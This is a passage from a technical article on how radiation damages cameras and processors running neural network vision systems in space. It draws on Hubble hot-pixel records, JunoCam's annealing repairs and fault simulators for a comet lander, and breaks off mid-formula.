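# Threat models for radiation-induced faults in neural network vision systems

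## How radiation corrupts cameras and the computers behind them

A radiation-induced fault is an error or lasting defect that energetic particles cause in an electronic device. Spacecraft encounter far more of these particles than machines on the ground, and aircraft encounter more the higher they fly. A neural network vision system pairs a camera with a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, that its designers fitted to example pictures. Radiation can cause faults in both the sensor that takes the picture and the computer that interprets it.

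Much of the research on how these networks fail concerns adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input that an attacker chooses in order to make the model err. Cosmic rays cause faults by chance, at rates engineers can measure, so these faults need their own assumptions about what can go wrong and how often. Work on satellites often leaves those assumptions out. *Machine Learning in Space* (Lange, Fontana and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 63 papers on machine learning aboard satellites in Earth orbit and found that 29 never mention radiation and only three propose a way to make a model more robust to natural hazards. Counting mentions is a crude measure, since seven of the papers include runs in orbit, where radiation was present even if the paper didn't mention it.

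### One picture from lens to output

In 2020, the European Space Agency's Φ-Sat-1 mission used a neural network to discard cloudy pictures of the Earth and save radio bandwidth. In a camera on such a satellite, light passes through the lens and falls on a silicon sensor with a grid of pixels. The light frees electrons in each pixel, which holds this charge until the exposure ends. During readout, a charge-coupled device (CCD) shifts the charge from pixel to pixel until it reaches an amplifier at the edge of the chip, whereas a CMOS sensor, the type in most phones, has an amplifier in each pixel. A converter then turns each charge into a whole number that represents the pixel's brightness.

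The picture goes into memory, which also holds the network's weights. A processor, often a graphics processor (GPU), runs the network layer by layer, mostly by multiplying large matrices. The last layer outputs a few scores, such as 0.93 for "cloud". Ordinary software then compares one of these scores with a threshold and keeps or deletes the picture.

Radiation can cause faults at each of these steps. Over years it can darken the lens glass. In the sensor, a particle can add false charge to a single frame or permanently damage a pixel. In the readout, radiation can shift the amplifiers' levels or, in a CCD, create defects that trap charge as it moves to the edge of the chip. It can flip a bit of the image or of a weight in memory, and corrupt an intermediate result in the processor. It can also corrupt the final scores, but they take up so little space that a particle is much less likely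 to hit them.

Lange and colleagues separate effects on the data from effects on the model. The distinction matters because running the same picture again will usually give the right output if the processor made a temporary error, but it can't expose a picture the sensor corrupted, since the output will be wrong in the same way each time.

### Where the particles come from

Radiation in orbit comes from three main sources. Galactic cosmic rays are atomic nuclei from outside the solar system, roughly 85 per cent protons, 14 per cent helium nuclei and 1 per cent heavier ions. They arrive at a low, fairly steady rate, with so much energy that the shielding a spacecraft can carry stops few of them. The Sun adds bursts of protons and heavier ions during flares and mass ejections. The Van Allen belts, doughnut-shaped regions around the Earth, contain electrons with energies up to about 10 MeV (million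 electronvolts) and protons with energies up to some hundreds of MeV, all trapped by the Earth's magnetic field.

Most low orbits lie below the inner radiation belt. Over the South Atlantic, however, the Earth's magnetic field is weaker and the belt dips towards the surface, so a satellite crossing this region, the South Atlantic Anomaly, encounters a much higher particle flux for several minutes. Faults in low orbit therefore cluster in place and time, which a daily average hides.

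Neutrons are the main cause of radiation-induced faults inside the atmosphere. Cosmic rays collide with nuclei in the air and produce showers of secondary particles, including neutrons, which travel a long way because they carry no charge. Engineers use the flux at New York City, 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, as their sea-level reference. The flux rises steeply with altitude.

### Three kinds of harm

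*Video Cameras used in Beam Instrumentation* (2020), an overview of cameras used next to particle accelerators, divides the harm radiation does to image sensors into total ionising dose, displacement damage and single-event effects. Spacecraft engineers use the same division for all electronics.

**Total ionising dose (TID)** is the ionising energy a device has absorbed so far, per unit of mass. It is measured in grays (one joule per kilogram) or the older rad (a hundredth of a gray). Radiation frees pairs of charges in the thin layers of silicon dioxide that insulate parts of the chip from one another. Some of the positive charges stay trapped, which makes nearby transistors switch at the wrong voltage or leak. *Total Ionizing Dose Effects on CMOS Image Sensor* (2023), on the sensor for the ULTRASAT space telescope, describes how, as these traps build up at the boundary of the oxide, the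 electric field of the light-collecting region can spread until it touches them, and charge then leaks into the pixel and affects the image.

**Displacement damage** consists of lasting defects in the silicon crystal. A proton or neutron knocks an atom out of place, leaving a gap, and the atom lodges elsewhere in the crystal. These defects make it easier for heat alone to free electrons, which the pixel collects as if light had freed them. Some defects heal when the silicon is warm enough.

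A single particle causes each **single-event effect (SEE)** by leaving a short trail of free charge as it crosses a circuit. These effects do not build up, so in a constant environment a chip is as likely to suffer one on its first day in orbit as on its last. A two-week design life reduces the risk only by shortening the exposure.

Two studies of sensors for X-ray astronomy show how the two cumulative kinds of damage differ. *Radiation effects on scientific CMOS sensors for X-ray astronomy* (2023) covers two sensors that received 5.3 × 10¹⁰ protons per square centimetre at 50 MeV. Their dark current, the charge that a pixel collects without any light, rose by a factor of 110 to 447 depending on temperature, but at −30 °C almost nothing else changed. The companion work, *Radiation Effects on Scientific CMOS Detectors for X-ray Astronomy* (2024), gives the ionising dose of those proton runs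 as 8.4 krad and reports tests of similar detectors up to 105 krad. Ionising dose changed more of the detectors' properties, including each pixel's zero level and readout noise, but the changes were small at −30 °C. The zero level rose by 5 brightness steps, and only 30 to 140 pixels shifted by more than 20 steps.

Absorbed dose alone is a poor guide to a camera's condition. A sensor that has absorbed 8 krad from protons can have far more dark current than one that has absorbed twelve times as much radiation but suffered little displacement damage. Rules of thumb are also unreliable. *Video Cameras used in Beam Instrumentation* puts the survival limit of ordinary CCD and CMOS sensors at 100 gray (10 krad), but the X-ray detectors absorbed ten times that dose with moderate damage.

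### What the damage looks like in a picture

Every sensor has some dark current, which adds unwanted electrons to its pixels throughout an exposure. A pixel that leaks 1,000 electrons per second gains 10 in a hundredth of a second and 10,000 in ten seconds. Dark current also increases with temperature, tenfold for every 20 °C in the proton-damaged sensors. A damaged camera that takes usable pictures with short exposures at low temperatures can therefore take poor ones when it is warm and the exposures are long.

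A **hot pixel** has a dark current far above its neighbours', so it looks too bright in every frame. Hot pixels are the most visible part of **fixed-pattern noise**, the pixel-to-pixel differences that stay in the same place from frame to frame. Both last until the defects heal, which may never happen. Because the pattern does not move, operators can photograph it with the shutter closed, then subtract it or mask the worst pixels.

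A damaged pixel's dark current may not stay fixed. In the ULTRASAT tests, ionising dose also increased the noise within single pixels, with most of the increase in the rare large jumps. The likely cause is random telegraph noise, in which a defect switches a pixel back and forth between two or more levels of dark current. A dark picture may therefore not match such a pixel a minute later.

A **streak** is a line of falsely bright pixels that a particle leaves when it crosses the sensor at a shallow angle. It affects only one frame. A particle that arrives head-on leaves a bright dot instead, and telling that dot from a hot pixel requires a second frame.

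### Faults in the computer

The mildest single-event effect in a digital chip is a brief voltage pulse that dies away. If a memory cell stores the pulse, or the particle strikes the cell itself, the result is a **single-event upset (SEU)**, a change of stored state, typically one flipped bit, that does no lasting damage. Upsets are routine in orbit. Lange and colleagues cite a data recorder on the OrbView-2 satellite that had more than 200 bit flips a day.

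A flipped bit does not damage the hardware, but it stays flipped until something overwrites it. In an intermediate result, this happens when the computer processes the next picture. A flipped bit in a weight that the computer loads only at start-up affects every later picture until someone reloads the weights or an error-correcting code (extra stored bits that let memory repair one flipped bit and detect two) repairs it.

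The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a standard 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the lowest bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. A single flip in an 8-bit integer changes the value by at most 128 steps.

A **single-event functional interrupt** is an upset in the circuits that control a chip. The chip may stop responding, reset itself or enter the wrong operating mode, and it often needs a restart. **Latch-up** is more dangerous. The particle switches on an unintended current path created by the way many chips are built, and the path keeps conducting like a short circuit. Lange and colleagues list latch-up as permanent damage, but the overview of accelerator cameras notes that switching the power off and on clears it if the current has not already burnt the circuit.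 They can both be right, because the outcome depends on the size of the current and how fast the power supply cuts it.

*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) classifies faults by their effect on the program running on the chip. A fault is **masked** if it has no effect on the output, for instance because the program never used the corrupted value. It is a **detected unrecoverable error (DUE)** if the program stops or the system crashes. It is **silent data corruption (SDC)** if the program finishes normally but gives a wrong output without warning.

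A neural network's last layer produces scores, but only the resulting decision matters, so silent data corruptions (SDCs) can be further divided by whether they change that decision. If a fault moves the cloud score from 0.93 to 0.91, the output is strictly wrong, but the system still discards the image. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues call such an SDC tolerable, and they call it critical when it changes the classification or the detected objects. A crash is visible, and a watchdog timer can restart the machine after it, whereas a critical SDC passes to the next part of the system as an ordinary result.

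### From a beam test to an error rate

Nobody can wait centuries for natural particles to strike one chip often enough for statistics, so engineers put the chip in a particle beam. Flux, written φ, is the number of particles per square centimetre per unit of time. Fluence, written Φ, is the number per square centimetre over the whole exposure. If the chip makes N errors during the test, its cross-section is

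$$\sigma = \frac{N}{\Phi}$$

in square centimetres. One can picture it as the size of a target: a particle that hits the target causes an error, and a particle that misses does nothing. The expected error rate in some other place is the cross-section times the flux there,

$$\lambda = \sigma \, \varphi .$$

Because the rates are small, engineers express them in failures in time (FIT), the number of failures per billion hours of operation. If λ is the error rate per hour, FIT = 10⁹ × λ.

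Suppose a beam delivers a million neutrons per square centimetre per second for 10,000 seconds, giving a fluence of 10¹⁰ neutrons per square centimetre. If the network gives 100 wrong outputs in that time, the cross-section is 100 / 10¹⁰ = 10⁻⁸ cm². At sea level, with 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, the expected rate is 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ errors per hour, which is 130 FIT, or one error in about 880 years. A thousand such chips would together produce one error about every 320 days. At a hundred times the sea-level flux, a single chip would produce an error about once every nine years.

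These figures are averages of a random process. The chance of at least one error within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), so the "880-year" error has a 63 per cent chance of occurring within 880 years and a small chance of occurring on the first day. The count N is also random, so a cross-section measured from 100 errors has an uncertainty of about 10 per cent, while one measured from four errors has an uncertainty of about 50 per cent.

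Published numbers need careful reading. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues write that they obtain the FIT rate by dividing errors by fluence, but that quotient is a cross-section, which must be multiplied by a flux to give a rate. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) shows the full calculation for GPU errors, including event counts, fluence and the New York flux. Even small rates matter in large installations. *Calculation of the High-Energy Neutron Flux for Anticipating Errors and Recovery Techniques* (2022) gives about 2,300 FIT for silent errors at the site of the Titan supercomputer when air pressure is 5 hectopascals below its reference value and the thinner air lets more neutrons through. That rate would mean about one error every 50 years for a single part, but it came to about one a day across all of Titan.

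A beam is also far more intense than natural radiation. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used a flux of about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, which delivers as many neutrons in an hour as would arrive in about 110,000 years at sea level. At that rate, two particles could cause faults in the same run, which would almost never happen outside the beam and would make error-correcting memory look less effective than it is. The team therefore kept the error rate below one per 1,000 executions.

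What the formula cannot do is carry a cross-section from one kind of particle to another. A heavy ion leaves a dense trail of charge in everything it crosses. A neutron leaves none; it has to hit a nucleus first, and the fragments of that collision do the harm, so most neutrons pass through without effect. Protons mostly act in the same indirect way. The cross-section also changes with energy, and the full expression adds up contributions over every particle type i and energy E:

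$$\lambda = \sum_i \int \sigma_i(E)\,\varphi_i(E)\,dE .$$

In the measurements behind the Titan calculation, slow ("thermal") neutrons had cross-sections that were far from negligible but mostly smaller than those of fast neutrons, by up to a factor of ten for some processors. A chip can pass a proton test and still latch up under a heavy cosmic-ray ion, because the ion can deposit more energy along its path. On the scale engineers use to measure this, the fragments that a 200 MeV proton knocks out of silicon reach about 15 MeV·cm²/mg, whereas designers of critical equipment for missions beyond low orbit want parts that withstand 60 to 75. A neutron result is therefore good evidence for aircraft and data centres, but weak evidence for orbit without proton and heavy-ion data.

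### Adversarial perturbations and what a threat model must specify

Researchers usually describe an adversarial perturbation as a small array of changes δ, added to a picture x so that the network f misreads x + δ. "Small" means a limit on ‖δ‖₀, the number of pixels that differ; ‖δ‖∞, the largest change to any one value; or ‖δ‖₂, the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Without a limit, an attacker could trivially succeed by replacing the entire picture.

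Radiation faults fit none of these limits well. Arithmetic on a greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, shows why.

| Fault | Pixels changed | Largest change | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hot pixel, 200 steps too bright | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| A streak of 50 pixels, each 200 steps too bright | 50 | 200 | about 1,414 |
| Dark current that lifts every pixel by 5 steps | 1,000,000 | 5 | 5,000 |

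Studies of attacks often limit the change to any pixel to 8 steps. That limit would permit the uniform brightening of the whole picture but exclude the single hot pixel, although a network might well tolerate both. The table omits bit flips in the network's weights because they don't change the picture.

The deeper difference is how δ arises. An attacker searches for the worst change within the limit, so what matters is whether any permitted δ fools the network. Radiation-induced changes are random, with a probability distribution determined by physics and the device, so what matters is how often they cause harm. A network may fail the attacker's test on nearly every picture and still be wrong very rarely under random faults.

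A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about what can go wrong, how often, how badly and whether anyone intends it. For an attack, it must specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and the maximum size of the change the attacker can make. Radiation has no intent, so its threat model instead specifies the type of fault and the part it strikes, the particle environment and the resulting fault rate, the size and shape of the corruption, and how long it lasts.

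Threat models can easily leave out how long a fault lasts, but duration affects how many faults appear in each picture. If a fault lasts only one frame, the number per picture depends on how many particles arrive during the exposure. At a flux of 10 particles per square centimetre per second, a sensor of one square centimetre takes one hit, on average, during a tenth-of-a-second exposure, whether in the first year of the mission or the fifth. Hot pixels persist between frames, so they accumulate. If a camera gains ten a day and none heal, a network that coped with the first week's pictures will face more than 3,600 hot pixels after a year.

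For single-event faults in the computer, the rate of harmful errors then has a simple form,

$$\lambda_{\text{critical}} = \sum_k \lambda_k \, P(\text{critical} \mid k),$$

where k runs over the types of fault. The rates λₖ come from the environment and the chip. The probabilities depend on the network and its task, and no radiation handbook lists them, so someone has to measure them by running the network with the faults in place.

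## JunoCam and Hubble: radiation damage in cameras that have flown

Two cameras show how radiation damage develops in flight. JunoCam, at Jupiter, failed and recovered several times within three years, while the Advanced Camera for Surveys on the Hubble Space Telescope has accumulated damaged pixels since 2002.

### JunoCam at Jupiter

NASA's Juno spacecraft has orbited Jupiter since 2016, and Jupiter's radiation belts are the most intense of any planet's. NASA included JunoCam, the spacecraft's colour camera, mainly to give the public pictures. Its optical unit sits outside the titanium vault that shields much of Juno's electronics. Engineers designed the camera to survive at least seven orbits, and it worked normally through the 34 orbits of the main mission, according to *NASA Shares How to Save Camera 370-Million-Miles Away Near Jupiter* (2025), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL).

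JunoCam first had trouble on Juno's 47th orbit, in December 2022, when its temperature rose abnormally for 36 minutes after the team switched it on for the flyby. JPL's *Juno Spacecraft Recovering Memory After 47th Flyby of Jupiter* (2022) lists four degraded pictures out of 90, two of them unusable and two very noisy. On the next flyby, the abnormally high temperatures lasted 23 hours. The team lost the first 214 pictures, but the last 44 were good, according to JPL's *NASA’s Juno Team Assessing Camera After 48th Flyby of Jupiter* (2023).

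The 47th flyby also disrupted Juno's computer. Controllers lost direct access to the memory that held the science data, most likely because of a radiation spike, and had to reboot the computer. One coincidence is weak evidence of a link between camera and computer faults, but both are more likely where the particle flux is high, so a threat model that treats them as independent will probably underestimate how often they occur together.

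Engineers diagnosed the camera from hundreds of millions of miles away, and the evidence pointed to a damaged voltage regulator in its power supply. With few options, they tried annealing, which means heating a damaged device to repair some of its defects. They used JunoCam's one heater to bring the camera to 25 °C, far warmer than usual, and it took crisp pictures for the next several orbits.

The problems returned by orbit 55 and affected nearly every picture by orbit 56. JPL's *Noisy JunoCam Image* (2025) shows one from 22 November 2023, with grain and horizontal lines across the whole frame. Michael Ravine, who leads the camera team at Malin Space Science Systems, called these pictures "full of streaks and noise". The streaks are parallel, which suggests a disturbance in the electronics that power or read the sensor. They are probably not particle tracks, which would run at many angles.

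Image processing did not help, and Juno was weeks away from a close pass of Jupiter's moon Io, so the team turned the heater up fully. Test pictures hardly improved in the first week, then improved dramatically a few days before the encounter. On 30 December 2023, JunoCam took pictures from 1,500 kilometres above Io that were almost as good as those from the start of the mission.

JunoCam recovered after both heatings, which is fair evidence that the heat helped. It is not proof, because the camera had also recovered without deliberate heating during the flybys of winter 2022–23, and there was no second, unheated JunoCam for comparison. The accounts also differ on the temperature, which matters to anyone who wants to repeat the treatment. Nautilus' *How Juno Can Still Beam Back Breathtaking Images of Jupiter* (2026) gives 25 °C as the temperature of the repair, next to pictures from before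 and after the second heating, whereas JPL gives that temperature only for the first, gentler attempt.

Noise returned during orbit 74, after the repair, and the team planned more annealing, according to *370-Million Mile Hail Mary Saves Camera Aboard NASA’s Jupiter Orbiter* (2025) from the Southwest Research Institute, which leads the mission's science. Those accounts of July 2025 appear to be the latest on the camera's condition. Universe Today's *Jupiter Is Much More Complicated Than Previously Thought, Says NASA* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the team called the spacecraft's health excellent on its 83rd orbit, but that describes Juno as a whole. The picture of the moon Thebe that NASA released the same month came from Juno's star-tracking camera, which is very sensitive in dim light, so using that camera is not evidence of JunoCam's condition.

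If the engineers were right about the regulator, JunoCam's fault was in one shared circuit. The fault corrupted whole frames at once and then disappeared for months, so JunoCam is a poor example of damage to individual pixels. Hubble's record is a much better example.

### From a displaced atom to a bright pixel

Astronauts installed the Advanced Camera for Surveys (ACS) on Hubble in March 2002. Its main detector, the Wide Field Channel, has two CCDs with about 17 million pixels in total. For most of the camera's life, the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs Hubble's science operations, has taken dark frames (exposures with the shutter closed) several times a week, so the institute has a history of nearly every pixel.

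When a proton from the radiation belts displaces a silicon atom, it leaves a vacancy that can pair with one of the phosphorus atoms manufacturers add to the silicon. According to STScI's *4.3 CCD Operations and Limitations*, this phosphorus-vacancy pair creates an energy level that undamaged silicon doesn't have.

In undamaged silicon, an electron is either bound to the crystal (in the "valence band") or free to move (in the "conduction band"). Crossing the gap between the two takes about 1.1 electronvolts. Light can supply that energy easily. Heat rarely can, because the typical thermal energy at room temperature, written kT, is only about 0.025 electronvolts, and the chance that heat supplies an energy E falls off as

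$$e^{-E/kT}.$$

A level near the middle of the gap lets the electron cross in two jumps of about 0.55 electronvolts each. By this formula, heat is billions of times more likely to supply the energy for one such jump than the full 1.1 electronvolts. The more often electrons cross, the brighter the pixel looks.

A strong local electric field can multiply the dark current from a defect, so two pixels with similar defects can have very different dark currents. STScI attributes the hottest pixels to such fields.

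The formula also explains why cooling works so well. In July 2006, STScI lowered the detector's temperature from −77 °C to −81 °C. This cut the number of hot pixels by almost half and returned the average dark current to what it had been eighteen months after launch. By 2011, new damage had more than offset these improvements.

### What counts as hot, and how the count grew

STScI's *4.3 Dark Current, Hot Pixels, and Cosmic Rays* defines a hot pixel as one that gains more than 0.14 electrons per second in the dark, and a warm pixel as one that gains between 0.06 and 0.14. STScI calls these definitions "somewhat arbitrary" and has changed them several times. From 2004 until January 2015, the threshold for a hot pixel was 0.08 electrons per second.

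The threshold for a hot pixel varies by instrument. For Wide Field Camera 3, a newer camera on the same telescope, STScI's *5.3 Dark Current and Hot Pixels* gives a threshold of 0.015 electrons per second, or 54 per hour. The median pixel in the ACS now gains between 53 and 65 electrons per hour, depending on which amplifier reads it, so about half or more of the older camera's pixels would count as hot by the newer camera's standard. A percentage of hot pixels is therefore meaningful only when the threshold and temperature are given.

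STScI's *2.1 SM4 Repair of ACS* reports that hot pixels made up 0.53 per cent of the ACS detector in January 2007 and 2.38 per cent in December 2025, or roughly 90,000 and 400,000 pixels. The share grew by about 0.10 percentage points per year, the same rate that STScI lists for the creation of new stable hot pixels. The agreement may be partly coincidental, since the comparison does not specify which hot-pixel threshold was used for the 2007 figure. If it was the older, lower threshold, the real growth was faster.

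The average dark current of ordinary pixels also rose, by about 2.7 electrons per hour each year between 2011 and 2024. Before launch, engineers had exposed similar CCDs to radiation equivalent to 2.5 and 5 years in orbit, and predicted an annual rise of about 1.5 electrons per hour. The actual rise was almost twice that, even though the engineers had tested the right type of detector and the orbit was well known.

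The number of hot pixels doesn't always grow steadily either. *SVOM/VT* (2026) describes the first year of the Visible Telescope on SVOM, a Chinese-French astronomy satellite, during which hot pixels increased faster when the Sun was active. The channel at −75 °C did better than the one at −65 °C, but its CCD also had a more radiation-resistant design, so the difference can't be attributed to temperature alone.

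The most important feature of the damage is its long tail, which an average doesn't show. A typical ACS pixel now gains about 0.016 electrons per second. The hot threshold is more than eight times that, and STScI's range for stable hot pixels extends to 20 electrons per second, over a thousand times the typical value. On a histogram, most pixels form a peak that moves slowly to the right over the years, while a thin tail of much hotter pixels grows beside it. Simulating the damage by adding Gaussian noise to each pixel reproduces the peak but misses nearly all of the tail.

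### How much heating heals

About once a month, STScI switches off the detector's coolers and warms it to about 20 °C over about 12 hours. To measure the effect, STScI takes four dark frames before the warming and four after, according to its *ACS Anneal Dates*. Nobody fully understands why such mild heat repairs silicon.

| Detector | Share healed per annealing | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| ACS Wide Field Channel, first two years | about 82% | hot pixels that had newly appeared |
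| ACS Wide Field Channel, recent years | 1–4% | all hot pixels |
| Hubble's Wide Field Camera 3 | at least 70% | hot pixels |
| SVOM's Visible Telescope, first year | about 50% | hot pixels |

The 82 per cent figure for the ACS is a share of new hot pixels, while the 3 per cent figure is a share of all its hot pixels. *The Photometric Performance and Calibration of the HST Advanced Camera For Surveys* reports about 800 new hot pixels a day in the camera's early years, at the old threshold and the warmer temperature. Over 28 days that makes 22,400. If annealing heals 82 per cent of them, about 4,000 remain permanently. These accumulate each month, so annealing heals a shrinking share of the total even if it keeps healing most of the new damage. Today 3 per cent of the ACS's hot pixels is still about 12,000 pixels.

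This may also explain why SVOM's young camera appears to recover so much better than Hubble's old one, although the two projects may define hot pixels differently. *The effects of cosmic rays and solar flares on the IRAC detectors* found a similar difference between hot pixels in an infrared detector on the Spitzer Space Telescope. Brief heating seemed to clear temporary ones but did little for long-lasting ones. *STIS Cycle 30 Calibration Programs* (2026) reports that each annealing reduces the number of hot pixels on Hubble's spectrograph on average, but many persist.

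Two groups of hot pixels, one that mostly heals at the next annealing and one that hardly heals at all, therefore fit the record better than a single healing rate. Very hot pixels heal more easily than warm ones, and annealing has no effect on the slow rise in ordinary pixels' dark current. A pixel counts as healed once its dark current falls below the threshold, even if it never returns to its original level.

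### Pixels that switch

The random telegraph noise suspected in the ULTRASAT sensor, also called random telegraph signal, occurs in the ACS too, where some pixels change level within minutes. STScI looks for it by comparing how much a pixel varies between dark frames with how much it should vary from ordinary noise. For each pixel and each month it computes

$$f = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S) - \mathrm{Mean}(E^2)}{\mathrm{Mean}(S)} + 1,$$

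where S is the pixel's value in each dark frame and E is its expected error. A pixel with only the expected noise scores about 1. Take one that spends half its time at 100 electrons per frame and half at 500. Its mean is 300 and the switching adds 40,000 to the variance, so f is about 134. For that mean, the limit STScI used until January 2025 was about 3.

About 0.2 per cent of the detector's pixels, some 34,000, are unstable. Some of these have a normal average dark current, so a search for pixels with high averages would miss them. The hottest pixels, those above about 20 electrons per second, have another kind of instability. Their dark current can fade during an exposure, so multiplying the rate by the exposure time gives the wrong total.

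### Dark frames, bad-pixel maps and what they miss

From dark frames, the pictures taken with the shutter closed, operators calculate the dark current D of each pixel in electrons per second. For an exposure of t seconds they then compute

$$\text{corrected} = \text{raw} - tD .$$

For many years, STScI took four 1,000-second dark frames and two half-second ones on three days each week. It combines about a month of these frames to average out noise and remove cosmic rays, then subtracts the average short frame from the average long one. It also makes a bad-pixel map that marks hot, warm and unstable pixels.

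Subtraction works well for a stable hot pixel, but not perfectly. A pixel that gains 20 electrons per second collects about 20,000 in 1,000 seconds, give or take 141, because electrons arrive at random. Subtraction removes the 20,000 but not the random variation. In some hot pixels the dark current also depends on how much charge the pixel already holds, so a frame taken in darkness gives the wrong value for a bright scene.

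Subtraction fails once a pixel is full. An ACS pixel saturates at about 77,400 electrons, after which more light hardly changes the reading. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*, note that neither calibration nor a plausible reconstruction can restore a unique measurement lost to saturation. A hot pixel that is not yet full will still saturate sooner under a bright object, because dark charge takes up part of its capacity.

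Subtracting an averaged dark frame does not correct a switching pixel. In the example above, the monthly dark frame would contain 300 electrons for a pixel that is always at 100 or 500. Subtraction then leaves the pixel 200 electrons too bright or too dark in every picture.

Dark frames must be recent to correct for new damage. *UVUDF* (2015), a survey of distant galaxies with Wide Field Camera 3, reports about 500 new hot pixels a day in that camera and new dark frames every three to five days. By the end of such a period, 1,500 to 2,500 new hot pixels may be missing from the correction. For the ACS, the best dark frame usually arrives several weeks after the picture. After annealing, an old dark frame causes the opposite error by subtracting charge that a healed pixel no longer collects, which leaves a dark "hole". Pixels can also heal by accident. When Hubble shut itself down on 28 March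 2025, the ACS detectors warmed up, and STScI had to split that month's calibration in two.

Some damage makes pixels too dark. In a "sink pixel", defects trap electrons during readout. An ordinary dark frame has too few electrons to reveal these pixels. *Evolution of Sink Pixels in ACS/WFC and Connection to Charge Transfer Efficiency* (2026) reports that STScI found them after it began lighting its dark frames with a weak lamp. They make up 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the detector and almost never recover.

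Similar traps catch part of a hot pixel's charge as it moves towards the amplifier and release it late into the pixels behind, leaving a trail that can make one defective pixel look like a short line. Ryon and Grogin (2024), in *Serial Charge Transfer Efficiency in ACS/WFC*, use these trails to measure the traps. The effect depends on the scene. SVOM's blue channel had trails in its dark frames after a year, but the team detected none in its astronomical pictures, because background light kept the traps full.

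A bad-pixel map identifies unreliable values but can't recover the light those pixels failed to record. Astronomers solve this by moving the telescope a few pixels between exposures, so that a working pixel records what the bad one missed. A satellite that must accept or delete a single picture can only estimate the missing values from neighbouring pixels.

### Using the records to model faults

Hubble's hot-pixel counts mean little for an Earth-observing camera until they are converted for its operating conditions, because Hubble's exposures are much longer and its detectors much colder. At −81 °C, a pixel at the hot threshold collects 0.014 electrons in a tenth of a second, too few to detect above the ACS's readout noise of about 4 to 6 electrons. The dark current of the proton-damaged X-ray sensors in the previous section rose tenfold for every 20 °C. If that rate held from −81 °C to 20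 °C, the same Hubble pixel would collect about 1,400 electrons in a tenth of a second at 20 °C, though this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The number of pixels affected by particle hits increases with exposure time. STScI finds that cosmic rays affect 1.5 to 3 per cent of the pixels in a 1,000-second exposure, about as many as are permanently hot. A tenth-of-a-second exposure in the same place would have only 25 to 50 affected pixels, but all 400,000 damaged pixels would still be there, however faint. A typical hit also covers several pixels because its charge spreads, and STScI suspects that many apparent one-pixel hits are really unstable pixels.

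A modeller can take a growth rate, a long-tailed distribution of brightness, and separate lifetimes for damage that heals and damage that persists from the Hubble data. JunoCam adds an intermittent fault that affects the whole frame and may respond to heat, but NASA's public accounts contain no pixel-level statistics for simulating it. Neither team tested how the damaged images changed a neural network's output. Their records can therefore help estimate the fault rates λₖ, but not the probability that a fault leads to a wrong decision.

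## Simulating sensor faults for a comet lander and an event camera

To test how a vision program behaves with a damaged camera, engineers need many faulty images and the exact location of the fault in each. Flight archives rarely provide both, so two research groups built simulators that add faults to clean data. A group at Delft University of Technology and Airbus based its simulator on engineers' experience and published studies of cameras. A group led from the University of Pittsburgh put a camera in a neutron beam and modelled the noise it recorded.

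### Six faults for a camera at a comet

*Addressing camera sensors faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for Astrone KI, a proposed spacecraft that would hop across comet 67P/Churyumov-Gerasimenko and navigate by camera. Software renders the comet using data from the European Space Agency's Rosetta mission. The simulated colour camera has 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and 256 brightness levels per colour. The simulator then adds six classes of fault.

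| Fault | Appearance | Range in the simulator | Is radiation a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken pixels | Single pixels with a false brightness | 10 to 150 per picture | Yes, the main one |
| Broken lines | Whole rows or columns, fully black or white | 1 to 5 per picture | Not in the team's account, which blames the readout electronics |
| Optics degradation | Blur across the picture | Blur filter 3 to 17 pixels wide | Partly, among several causes |
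| Dust on the lens | Soft dark spots | 30 to 100 grains | No |
| Straylight | Flares and glare | 1 to 10 flares | No, sunlight reflects inside the lens |
| Vignetting | Darkening towards the edges | Mild to strong | No, it follows from the angle of the light |

The team lists charged particles among the causes of lens wear, along with ultraviolet light, micrometeoroids and dust. The simulator represents all of this wear as blur, so it leaves out the darkening that radiation causes in glass. It also has no class for streaks from passing particles or for whole-frame noise like JunoCam's.

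Gallon and colleagues include a table suggesting which faults matter for each kind of mission. They mark broken pixels as relevant to comet and interplanetary missions but not to Earth observation, though in a footnote they tell users to adapt the radiation environment carefully. Hubble's hot pixels formed in low Earth orbit, so anyone simulating an Earth-observing camera should follow the footnote rather than the table.

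### How bright a hot pixel gets

For hot pixels, the team borrowed a model from Glenn Chapman, Israel Koren and colleagues, who have tracked defects in ordinary digital cameras for years. In the dark, a healthy pixel gives nearly the same output however long the exposure. A hot pixel's output rises in a straight line with exposure time, and a higher sensitivity setting (ISO) amplifies it. In symbols, the output is

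$$y = g\,[\,b + (L + D)\,t\,],$$

where t is the exposure time, L the signal from light per second, D the dark current, b a fixed offset and g the gain set by the ISO. Once y reaches full brightness, it stops rising. Leung, Chapman and colleagues (2010), in *Analyzing the impact of ISO on digital imager defects*, added the gain to the model, which let them find defects even in short exposures taken at high ISO.

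The offset matters because it does not shrink with the exposure. *What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?* (Coelho Silva Meneses, 2021) gives an example of a hot pixel whose fitted dark response is y = 0.1018 + 1.8581x. Suppose y is a share of full brightness and x is the exposure in seconds. At a thirtieth of a second, the pixel reads 0.16, or 42 steps out of 255, and 26 of those steps come from the offset. At a quarter of a second it reads 144 steps, and after 0.48 seconds it is fully white. Doubling the gain doubles the reading at a thirtieth of a second to about 84 steps, and the pixel turns white after 0.21 seconds. A correction that multiplies the dark current by the exposure time but ignores the offset would leave those 26 steps in every picture.

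The same research group also measured how many hot pixels appear. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical formula for rates of hot pixel defects*, fitted power laws to the number of defects per unit area of sensor. With S for pixel size and I for ISO, the density is proportional to

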